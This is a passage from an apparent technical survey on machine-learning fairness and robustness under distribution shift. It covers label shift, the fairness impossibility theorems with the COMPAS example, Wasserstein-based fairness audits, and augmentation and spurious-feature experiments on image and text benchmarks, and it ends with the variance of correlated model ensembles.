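The result rests on one assumption. Write $a$ for the group, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the true answer. Then

$$P_{new}(x \mid y, a) = P_{old}(x \mid y, a).$$

This is label shift applied to each group separately: only the numbers of positive and negative cases change.

Equalised odds carries over exactly under this assumption. A group's true positive rate is an average over its positive cases alone, and its false positive rate is an average over its negative cases alone, so neither depends on how many of each the group has. Failures carry over too, so a model that starts with a ten-point gap in false positive rates keeps it.

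The selection rate counts both kinds of case together. The earlier formula for it can be rearranged as

$$\text{selection rate} = \text{FPR} + p \times (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}),$$

where $p$ is the group's share of positive cases, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. For any model that does better than guessing, the selection rate rises in a straight line with $p$.

Suppose 20% of each group are positive cases, and a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. It selects 24% of each group. Now suppose the share of positive cases in group B rises to 40%.

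| Measure | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| False positive share | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Precision (positive cases as a share of those selected) | 67% | 67% | 84% |

The impact ratio falls from 1 to 24 / 38, or 0.63. If the model picks job candidates, group A's ratio is now well below four-fifths, although neither its members nor the way the model treats them has changed. If the model flags people for fraud, group B has the grounds for complaint, because its members are flagged more often. But the false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose for its welfare model, has improved for group B, because the group now contains fewer people whom the model could flag by mistake.

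Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity can survive such a change only if the model is no better than guessing or the changes in the two groups happen to balance:

$$\Delta p_A \times (\text{TPR}_A - \text{FPR}_A) = \Delta p_B \times (\text{TPR}_B - \text{FPR}_B).$$

In the example, the two bracketed terms are equal, so parity survives only if both groups' shares of positive cases change by the same number of percentage points. A recession would preserve parity if it added ten points to both groups' default rates, but not if it raised group B's rate more.

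Precision also changes. The odds that a selected person is a positive case equal the group's odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplied by TPR / FPR, which is 8 here. Group B's odds rise from 1:4 to 2:3, so the odds among selected people rise from 2:1 to 16:3. Precision stays equal across the groups only if both groups' odds change by the same factor.

The model's probabilities also become wrong for group B. The group's odds have risen by a factor of 8/3, so a score that used to mean a 50% chance now means 73%. An office might sensibly correct the scores and keep its cut-off at 50%. It would then select everyone in group B whose old score was above 27%, which would normally raise both the true and the false positive rate in that group alone. Equalised odds would then no longer hold, because the guarantee that it survives the shift applies only while the decision rule stays the same.

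Something similar happens when a developer restores demographic parity. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating each group's new share of positive cases from unlabelled data, correcting the scores, and choosing a separate cut-off for each group so that the selection rates match. They tested this on artificial data in which one group's share of positive cases rose from 30% to 50% and the other's fell from 50% to 30%. The gap in selection rates fell from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0, and accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%. But the gap in error rates (the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates) rose from about 3 points to 15. Choosing new cut-offs without correcting the scores reduced the selection-rate gap to 2.3 points, so the correction added little to parity.

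They also used Adult, a set of US census records, with gender as the group and income as the outcome to predict. With positive shares of 15% and 40%, the method cut the selection gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. With shares of 20% and 25%, accuracy fell by only half a point. Because they constructed the shift to satisfy their assumption in both experiments, the results confirm the algebra but don't show that real populations change this way.

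The assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the extra positive cases in group B are of a new kind, and the model catches only half of them. The true positive rate in group B drops to 65%, so equalised odds no longer holds. If the model had caught the new cases as reliably as the old ones, group B's selection rate would have been 38% and the impact ratio 0.63. Instead the selection rate is 32% and the impact ratio is 0.75, which makes the model look fairer by that measure.

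An office without the true answers would also misjudge the population. One standard way to estimate the share of positive cases, which Asiaee and Aryan use, calculates it from the selection rate and the old error rates. Here it gives (0.32 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 31%, when the true share is 40%. The office would also keep reporting the old true positive rate of 80%. Only a sample of cases with known answers would reveal the problem. The shifts that researchers have measured between hospitals, covered in a later section, are a better guide to how often it arises.

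### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Once the groups in the example have different base rates (shares of positive cases), retraining can't make every measure equal again unless the model predicts perfectly. Two papers proved versions of this at about the same time.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, deals with yes-or-no decisions. Counting the four kinds of case in a confusion matrix gives

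$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they can't also have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. Any two of the three measures can still match across the groups.

This settled part of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally precise for both groups. Both findings were accurate. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so $p/(1-p)$ was 1.04 and 0.64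 respectively. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The true positive rate was in fact higher for black defendants, which widens the gap.

The theorem takes these records as correct, so it cannot separate real differences in reoffending from differences in how often police catch reoffenders.

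Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, deal with probability scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups. Of the people in a group who get a score of 30%, 30% are positive cases, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class. Positive cases get the same average score in each group.
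- Balance for the negative class. Negative cases get the same average score in each group.

They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. They also prove that all three can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

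The reason is short. Let $u$ be the average score of positive cases and $v$ the average score of negative cases, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

must hold for both groups. Two different values of $p$ can satisfy this only if $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, which is perfect prediction. With $u = 0.6$ and $v = 0.1$, for instance, the equation holds at a base rate of 20%. In a group with a base rate of 40% the average score would be 30%, so the scores would understate that group's risk by ten points.

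The theorem allows a model to improve on one fairness measure without getting worse on another, though people sometimes think it rules this out. Suppose group A stays as in the table, and for group B, whose base rate is 40%, the model starts with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 30%. Better data on group B then raise the true positive rate to 70% and lower the false positive rate to 15%.

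| Gap between groups A and B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 30 points | 10 points |
| False positive rate | 20 points | 5 points |
| Precision | 14 points | 9 points |
| Selection rate | 14 points | 13 points |

All four gaps shrink, and the predictions for group B get better. The theorem rules out eliminating the first three gaps, but a developer whose model predicts badly for one group can usually improve it a lot before that limit matters.

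### Guarantees for a range of populations

Some methods try to protect against every shift up to a certain size, so the developer doesn't have to predict a particular one. But the developer still has to choose the kind of shift and its maximum size in advance.

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) audits a finished model in this way. It measures the size of a shift by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least average distance the inputs must move to turn one population into the other. The audit looks for the largest fairness gap in any population within a chosen distance, or radius, of the data.

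It does this by measuring how far each person's input is from one that would change the model's decision. The gap grows fastest if people in one group who narrowly missed selection become selected, while people in the other group who were narrowly selected lose their selection. In the simplest version, every input can move by up to the radius. If 3% of group B are within that distance of being selected and 2% of group A are within that distance of losing their selection, a model with no gap today could have a five-point gap in group B's favour.

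Fairness is hard to certify for small groups. In a sample of 1,000 people with 100 in the minority, changing one decision moves the minority's selection rate by 1 percentage point and the majority's by about 0.1 percentage points.

The audit assumes that nobody's group or true answer changes, so base rates and group sizes stay fixed while the inputs change. Asiaee and Aryan assume that base rates change while the distribution of inputs within each group and answer stays fixed. A hospital whose new patients are more often ill and are also scanned on a different machine would fall outside both guarantees. The radius is also hard to choose, because nobody can tell from existing data how far away the next population will be, and that distance depends on the units of the features, as the effect of added noise does.

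Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with a large enough sample, the worst gap the audit finds is very likely to be at least as large as the true gap in the population the sample came from. They checked this on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit. They drew 1,000 applications, trained a classifier and ran the audit with a radius of 0.01, and repeated this 10,000 times. The worst gap the audit found was usually larger than the gap on the full dataset, as the proof predicts. But every sample came from that dataset, so the test shows that the audit protects against an unlucky sample but provides little evidence about a new population.

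Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, tested their method on new populations. Their main guarantee concerns changes in the mix of groups. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. Under demographic parity, where the model selects both groups at the same rate, the overall rate would stay the same.

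When only the mix of groups changes, everything within each group stays the same, and so does the gap between groups. The overall selection rate can still change, which matters to an office with a fixed number of investigators. Taturyan and colleagues keep that rate near a target by blending 30 models, trained on data reweighted to different mixes, with a few simpler ones. The guarantee covers every mix in a chosen range at once, but this version doesn't cover changes in base rates within groups.

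They trained models to predict income using data on 80,000 Californians from the 2018 American Community Survey, with race defining the groups. They then tested the models on 11 other states where between 68% and 95% of residents were White. They compared the method with plain training and several fairness methods, including Shifty, an earlier method that also offers guarantees when the mix of groups changes.

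| Method | Average accuracy | Average gap in selection rates | Largest miss from the target overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Training with a parity constraint | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Adjusting the outputs after training | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Stability method | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

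The stability method stayed closest to the target and lost no accuracy. Plain training also came closer to the target than the two ordinary fairness methods did, but it had an advantage because the target was its own average prediction in California.

All the fairness methods had a tolerance of about one percentage point for the gap between groups, but the stability method's gap averaged five times that in the new states. A change in the racial mix alone could not have caused this, so the states must also differ in the people within each group, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Only Shifty stayed within the tolerance, and it lost about ten points of accuracy in doing so.

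## Laboratory experiments on noise and data augmentation

Most proofs about noise and augmentation concern linear models or very small networks. Experiments can test the same ideas on the larger networks that people use. In the laboratory, researchers add the disturbance or the spurious feature themselves, so they know what changed between training and testing.

### Training on one kind of noise

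Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort photos into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time. The researchers distorted the training photos in several ways. To a person, uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, looks much like salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

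Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a wide margin, though the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, and vice versa. Adding more distortions to the training data did not solve the problem. A network trained on eight distortions, with one of the two kinds of noise left out, did well on all eight but reached only 11–14% accuracy on the missing noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

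Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) had more success with noise. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, they found that training with random noise of a carefully chosen strength also helped with corruptions that were not in the training data. Their network matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photos altered by 15 types of corruption, such as blur and fog. The photos come from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes.

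Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suggest that an augmentation helps with a corruption if it sometimes produces pictures that resemble the corrupted ones, which could account for both results. To test this, they combined nine simple transformations, such as sideways shifts and colour changes, into 512 training schemes. For each scheme, they generated 100,000 augmentations and used the internal features of a trained network to measure how close the nearest one came to each corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, schemes that came closer clearly tended to have lower error (a rank correlation above 0.6).

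Data augmentation can improve performance on an image corruption even when the two resemble each other by accident. Overlaying several shifted copies of a photo makes it look blurred, and networks trained on such pictures did better on motion blur even though blur was not among the transformations. Colour changes gave no such benefit. Augmentation can also help when few training pictures resemble the corruption. In a test that mixed two augmentations, error on one kind of noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

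A method could do well on ImageNet-C because its training images happen to resemble the benchmark's. To test this, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least similar to the originals. They set the severity so that a network trained with only ordinary augmentation had about the same error, 58%, on both sets. The table shows how many percentage points each method took off that error.

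| Augmentation | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (an automatically chosen mix of transformations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT (noise trained to be as harmful as possible) | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix (several transformations blended together) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

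Every method still helped, so the networks had learned something that carried over. But Patch Gaussian lost seven-eighths of its benefit, and Rusak and colleagues' ANT lost more than half. The broader mixtures kept more of their benefit. The exact figures depend heavily on which corruptions the benchmark contains. Without two of the ten corruptions, Patch Gaussian's error would have been 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary network.

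Augmentation is still a dominant approach to this problem, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Developers reading a new benchmark score should therefore ask how closely the training images resemble the test corruptions, even if the method formally excludes those corruptions from training.

### Cropping and the classes that lose accuracy

The most widely used augmentation for photos cuts out a random part of the picture, sometimes only 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found that strong cropping raised average accuracy on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on some classes by as much as 20%. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, re-examined this finding. (Balestriero is one of the colleagues.)

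Kirichenko and colleagues found that ambiguous labels explain part of the accuracy that some classes lose under stronger cropping. ImageNet gives each photo one label even when several would be correct. With stronger cropping, accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% on the original labels. But when the researchers accepted any label that human annotators had judged plausible, accuracy on that class was highest with the strongest cropping. Across the 50 worst-hit classes, the average loss was five percentage points on the original labels and one point when any plausible label counted.

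They had picked those 50 classes for their losses on the original labels, so this comparison overstates how much the corrected labels reduce the losses. Among all 1,000 classes, 83 lost more than four points on the original labels, and 37 still did on the corrected ones. None lost more than 11 points.

The remaining losses occur because cropping makes classes overlap. A small crop from a photo of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to classify wheels as cars and becomes less accurate on the class "wheel". The same happens with violins and cellos, and with frying pans and woks. About a tenth of the confusions among the most affected classes involve unrelated things that share a texture or shape, such as bath towels and pillows.

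A developer who wants to improve accuracy on the class "wheel" should therefore crop photos of cars less. Balestriero and colleagues had instead tried turning off random cropping for the classes that lost accuracy, which made matters worse.

| Training | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 worst-hit classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cropping for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild cropping for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
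| No random cropping for the classes that lose accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted cropping for the 50 classes with the largest rise in false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The last approach recovers nearly half of the accuracy that the worst-hit classes had lost, while barely lowering average accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues appear to have chosen the cropping strengths using the same photos on which they measured accuracy, so the gain on new photos could be smaller.

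Classes with little data were at greater risk. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training photos than the rest, 21% were among the worst hit, compared with at most 10% of all ImageNet classes.

### Editing a known spurious feature

Augmentation can work very well when developers know the spurious feature and can edit it. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski studied black frames around the edges of skin lesion photos in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023). In about 4,000 labelled photos, frames appeared in 26% of malignant cases and 5% of benign ones. When the researchers pasted frames onto every test photo, one network, DenseNet121, changed its answer for 25.6% of the photos, nearly always from benign to malignant.

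They retrained the network after adding frames to a random half of the training photos, regardless of diagnosis. It then changed its answer for only 0.7% of the test photos. For a vision transformer, another type of network, the figure fell from 66.6% to 2.1%. The test frames had different designs from the training frames, so the networks had not just memorised particular frames.

The paper's abstract calls the increase in errors negligible, which is true for DenseNet121 but not in every case. DenseNet121's F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, was 88.2% on photos without added frames both before and after the repair. The score of a third network, EfficientNet-B2, fell from 86.6% to 79.1%. When the researchers added ruler marks instead of frames, the vision transformer's score fell from 88.9% to 80.3%. A developer would need to check each network for such a drop.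 The experiment measured only how the networks responded to a pasted object, so it doesn't show whether the repaired networks diagnose patients better at a new clinic.

Another approach is to alter everything outside the object. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, had an outline of the object in each photo, so they did not need to know which part of the background was misleading. Plain training gave 82.0% accuracy on ordinary photos but 47.5% when each object appeared on a background from another class. Adding training copies with scrambled background pixels raised these figures to 83.5% and 53.3%. The combination that did best on mismatched backgrounds also included copies with the object removed, which taught the network not to give the object's label to the background alone, and a penalty for sensitivity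 to background pixels. It reached 55.5% on those backgrounds, still 26 points lower than on ordinary photos.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) obtained larger gains with more precise edits. The tests included Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of the dog benchmark Spawrious in which each breed has one usual background. They also included UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the label. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

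| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | not available | not available |
| AI-generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| Group DRO, using group labels | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% |

The exact edits beat a method that had group labels. But they swap the same backgrounds and objects that the benchmarks' makers used to build the pictures, so their results are the best that targeted augmentation could achieve. A developer with ordinary photos would need an image editor, and the generated edits were much less effective. They seldom damaged the main object but often failed to change the spurious feature. Only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check switched the background from one type to the other.

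On CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature for hair colour, the generated edits gave no improvement. In one of three runs, a quality check rejected the edit that changed gender and kept one about beards. In the other two, it rejected every edit.

### Removing one spurious feature when there are several

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported that removing one spurious feature can make a network rely more on another. Alavi saw the same pattern on UrbanCars with Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to the examples a first network got wrong. The method closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds but widened the gap caused by misleading objects to 16.4 points.

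Alavi offers an explanation based on a linear model, in which each feature raises or lowers the score of the right answer. A correct background can outweigh a misleading object. If training removes the background's influence, the object determines the prediction, even if the network relies on it no more than before.

Suppose a model that identifies birds gives the bird a weight of 1, the background 4 and a watermark 2 (the numbers are invented), and that the weights of misleading features are subtracted. On a photo where only the watermark is misleading, the total is $1 + 4 - 2 = 3$, and the model is right. If the model ignores the background, the total becomes $1 - 2 = -1$, and it is wrong, even though the watermark's weight has not changed. The total for the hardest photos, where both the background and the watermark mislead, rises from $-5$ to $-1$. If the bird had a weight of 3, ignoring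 only the background would be enough to get every photo right.

Alavi tested this by adding watermarks to the Waterbirds pictures. Randomising the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and to 98.2% with both randomised. A partial repair is therefore usually worth making, but it can hurt people or cases that the removed feature helped.

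The harm was greater when there were more spurious features. In an experiment on photos of cats and dogs, Alavi added eight artificial spurious features, such as tints and borders, and randomised four of them during training. Accuracy fell by 42 points on photos where the only misleading features came from the other four. Randomising some spurious features did not stop the network from relying on the rest.

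Large-scale pretraining does not remove the effect, although it makes the repair easier. Alavi repeated the watermark experiment with CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions, and the average changes all went in the predicted direction. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, worked almost as well as retraining the whole network, with worst-group accuracy of 95.7% compared with 98.2%. The pretrained network already recognised the birds well, so retraining only had to increase their weight in the answer. In the cat and dog experiment with four spurious features, where the network had no pretraining, retraining the last layer gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for the whole network.

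Much less is known about how several spurious features interact in language models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of how language models misuse the examples in their prompts, leaves the question to future research. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for reducing reliance on several features at once in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but says the effects of their interaction are unknown. In one of its tests, combining a strong spurious feature with a weak one seems to have made the model rely less on the strong one, so the features do not always reinforce each other.

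### How methods look for the spurious feature

Developers often start with a suspicion about which features bias a model, and it may be incomplete. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, found that a network trained to recognise hair colour on CelebA also responded to skin colour, and was likely to misclassify blond people with brown skin. A developer who balanced the data by gender could easily miss this.

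Wang and colleagues use human judgement to find spurious features in an unusually interpretable network. For each class, they pick out the internal features that contribute most to the network's prediction. People then look at the five photos that activate each feature most strongly, with heat maps of the relevant areas, and decide whether the feature is part of the object. On ImageNet, they judged 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, such as water for otters.

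The researchers then ranked the photos in each class by how strongly the spurious features appeared. All 89 models they tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on photos without those features. They retrained the last layer of five models on the 100 photos per class in which the features were weakest. This reduced the gap to less than five points and lowered overall accuracy by one to three points. Retraining on photos that the model had misclassified did not close the gap, and it lowered overall accuracy more. A model can misclassify a photo for many reasons, so misclassified photos are a poor substitute for photos that lack the spurious features.

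Their results also show why a developer should not remove a feature from every class. Flowers are a spurious feature for monarch butterflies but a core feature for daisies. Nearly two-thirds of the spurious features they found were core features of some other class.

Finding spurious features this way takes human labour, so other methods try to infer them from the training process. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, train a network once and record its loss on each example throughout. They split each class into two clusters with different loss histories and assume that the smaller cluster contains the examples that contradict the spurious feature. They then duplicate examples from that cluster until the two are the same size. (They call the method Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation, or TAB, but it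 is a form of reweighting, because it doesn't edit the examples.)

The smaller cluster contained only 29–66% of the contradictory examples, depending on the dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on handwritten digits with misleading colours, slightly higher than with Group DRO, and from 44.9% to 55.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA it rose only from 34.8% to 40.0%, while Group DRO, which had the group labels, reached 85.7%.

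Hiding the wrong features can be worse than attempting no repair. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested MaskTune, which covers the part of each picture that a first network relied on most and then continues training. The mask can therefore hide either the background or the object, depending on which the first network relied on. On the coloured digits, MaskTune reduced worst-group accuracy from 47.0% to 13.9%, which the researchers attribute to masks that covered relevant features.

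Without group labels, developers normally choose a method's settings by average accuracy, which can be a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. For Just Train Twice on the Waterbirds dataset, the best setting the researchers tried gave a worst-group accuracy 36% higher than the setting chosen by average accuracy.

Alavi uses AI models to propose spurious features. A vision-language model describes the photos that are difficult for a network and those the network classifies correctly with high confidence. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the network relies on the background". The method then edits that feature to test whether the network's output changes. It correctly identified the background on Waterbirds, both spurious features on UrbanCars, and gender on CelebA.

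The test needs a control because a large edit can change the output for other reasons. At first, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. After Alavi required each real edit to have a larger effect than a placebo, the false confirmations fell to zero.

### Edits that change the right answer

Even a test with a good control shows only which features a network uses, and some of those are core features. In the Waterbirds experiment with watermarks, the procedure flagged the background and the watermark, but also an edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class. Training on that edit while keeping the old label would teach the network to ignore the bird. Alavi caught the mistake by checking a sample of edited pictures against the correct labels. Without that check, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

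When data augmentation randomises only some of the spurious features, a few bad edits can undo most of its benefit. Alavi randomised the background but not the watermark, and replaced the bird in 5% of the training pictures without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%. Each replacement makes the bird a less reliable predictor of the recorded label, while the watermark still matches it.

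The network tolerated more bad edits when training also randomised the watermark, since it had no spurious feature left to rely on. But the tolerance was lower than Alavi had predicted, partly because one class made up only 21% of the data. When a fifth or more of the edits were wrong, the network simply predicted the more common class.

Edits can also go wrong by leaving unnatural traces. In one of their methods, Chang and colleagues removed the object and filled the hole with repeated tiles of background. Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 45.9% on backgrounds from another class and from 71.0% to 58.8% on backgrounds from the same class.

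### Counterfactual data augmentation for text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of texts that differ from the originals in one chosen respect. Some copies change a detail that should not matter, such as "he" to "she", and keep the label. Others change the part that does matter, such as "superb" to "tedious" in a film review, and change the label too. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton studied training on such data in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). Joshi and He assessed it more critically in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022). Alavi cites both papers to support the claim that such data can be ineffective or harmful, and cites the second for edits that changed the meaning on which the label depended.

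Swapping pronouns or names leaves any other clues to gender in place. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues point out that a CV with no stated gender may still mention a hobby or use adjectives that are more common among women. A hiring model trained on CVs with swapped pronouns could learn to rely on these clues instead, much as the bird classifier could still rely on the watermark.

Alavi also ran an experiment on text, in which a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models often learn to predict yes when the two sentences share most of their words, which gives the wrong answer for a pair like "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". On HANS, a test set designed to expose such shortcuts, plain training gave 59.0% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

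Training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting raised accuracy to 64.7%. Selecting among them based on the model's mistakes gave 62.8%, and that search had confirmed only features of writing style. For this task, applying every plausible kind of rewriting worked at least as well as trying to identify the spurious feature first, but the model still got more than a third of the test wrong.

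## Ensembles: what averaging models removes and what it keeps

Noise injection and data augmentation change what a single model learns, while an ensemble combines the outputs of several models. This helps more when the models' mistakes are less similar, and which groups benefit depends on which inputs the models disagree on.

### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a developer trains many models with the same procedure, each on a different sample of data or from a different random starting point. Write $f(x)$ for one model's prediction, $\bar f(x)$ for the average prediction of all such models, and $g(x)$ for the best possible prediction, which is the average of $y$ over all cases with input $x$. The expected squared error at $x$ splits into three parts:

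$$E[(f(x)-y)^2] = E[(y-g(x))^2] + (\bar f(x)-g(x))^2 + E[(f(x)-\bar f(x))^2].$$

A model's expected squared error has three parts. The first is irreducible noise, which exists because two people with identical records can have different outcomes. The second is squared bias, where "bias" is the statistical term for the error a training procedure makes on average and does not refer to demographic groups. The third is variance, the scatter of individual models around their average. Averaging several models reduces only the variance.

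Take $M$ models whose predictions each have variance $v$, with correlation $r$ between every pair. The variance of their sum contains $M$ terms of size $v$ and $M(M-1)$ terms of size $rv$. Dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of their average:

$$\frac{Mv + M(M-1)rv}{M^2} = v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

With $v = 1$, $r = 0.6$ and ten models, this is 0.64, and no number of models takes it below 0.6.

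| Correlation between models | Variance with 2 models | With 10 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Averaging doesn't remove an error that every model makes, because that error is part of the bias. In the earlier linear example, models trained on small samples would have weights scattered around those of plain training, and averaging would cancel the scatter. If the spurious feature then changed sign, the ensemble would still predict about −0.5 for a case with $y = 1$, and adding models would make that prediction more stable without correcting it.

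Neural networks often make the same errors because, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains, a network that fits most training examples with a spurious feature gets little further signal to learn the core feature.

Voting can make a shared weakness worse. If each of 101 models independently has a 60% chance of getting a case wrong, their majority vote will be wrong about 98% of the time.

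### How similar models are in practice

Models from different companies can make very similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If the three had equally large errors, averaging them would remove only 12–17% of the error variance. But some of this correlation comes from irreducible noise in the outcomes, which affects all three forecasts equally, so even three forecasters who all gave the true probability would have identical errors.

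*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by looking at which wrong answer the models choose. On one benchmark, two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when they were wrong, so an ensemble of the most accurate models may have less variety.

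Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the loss as an effective number of independent models:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)r}.$$

Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. In tests, panels of four models that scored written answers were each equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

Afrin and Shihab prove that agreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its models share, although developers sometimes treat agreement as evidence that a prediction is safe. If three models each give an answer 8 points, its true quality could be 8, or it could be 5 and every model scored it three points too high. Distinguishing these cases requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a checked answer.

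### Apparent unfairness from a single training run

Variance matters for fairness research because most experiments compare only a few trained models. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much the prediction about a person depends on the training run. They resampled the training data 101 times, trained a model on each sample, and calculated how often two of the models agreed about the same person, which they call self-consistency. It is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly.

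When random forests, which combine many decision trees, were trained on the defendants' records in the COMPAS dataset, about half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 18 in 100 models disagreed with the majority prediction for each of them. For nearly a quarter of defendants, the models split almost evenly, so the prediction depended mostly on which model the developer happened to keep.

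Each group's error rate also varied widely between individual models trained with the same procedure. This variation can make a fairness method look effective when it does nothing. A developer might find a large gap between groups in one model, apply the method, retrain, and get a smaller gap purely by chance.

Cooper and colleagues then had the 101 models vote and withheld a prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75. In a two-stage version, each of the 101 voters was an ensemble, which made the voters more consistent. The table shows the gap in error rates between groups, in percentage points. The voting columns cover only the people who received a prediction.

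| Data and gap | Average single model | Vote | Two-stage vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, false positive rate by race (logistic regression) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Old Adult census data, false negative rate by sex (random forests) | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgage applications, false negative rate by ethnicity (random forests) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

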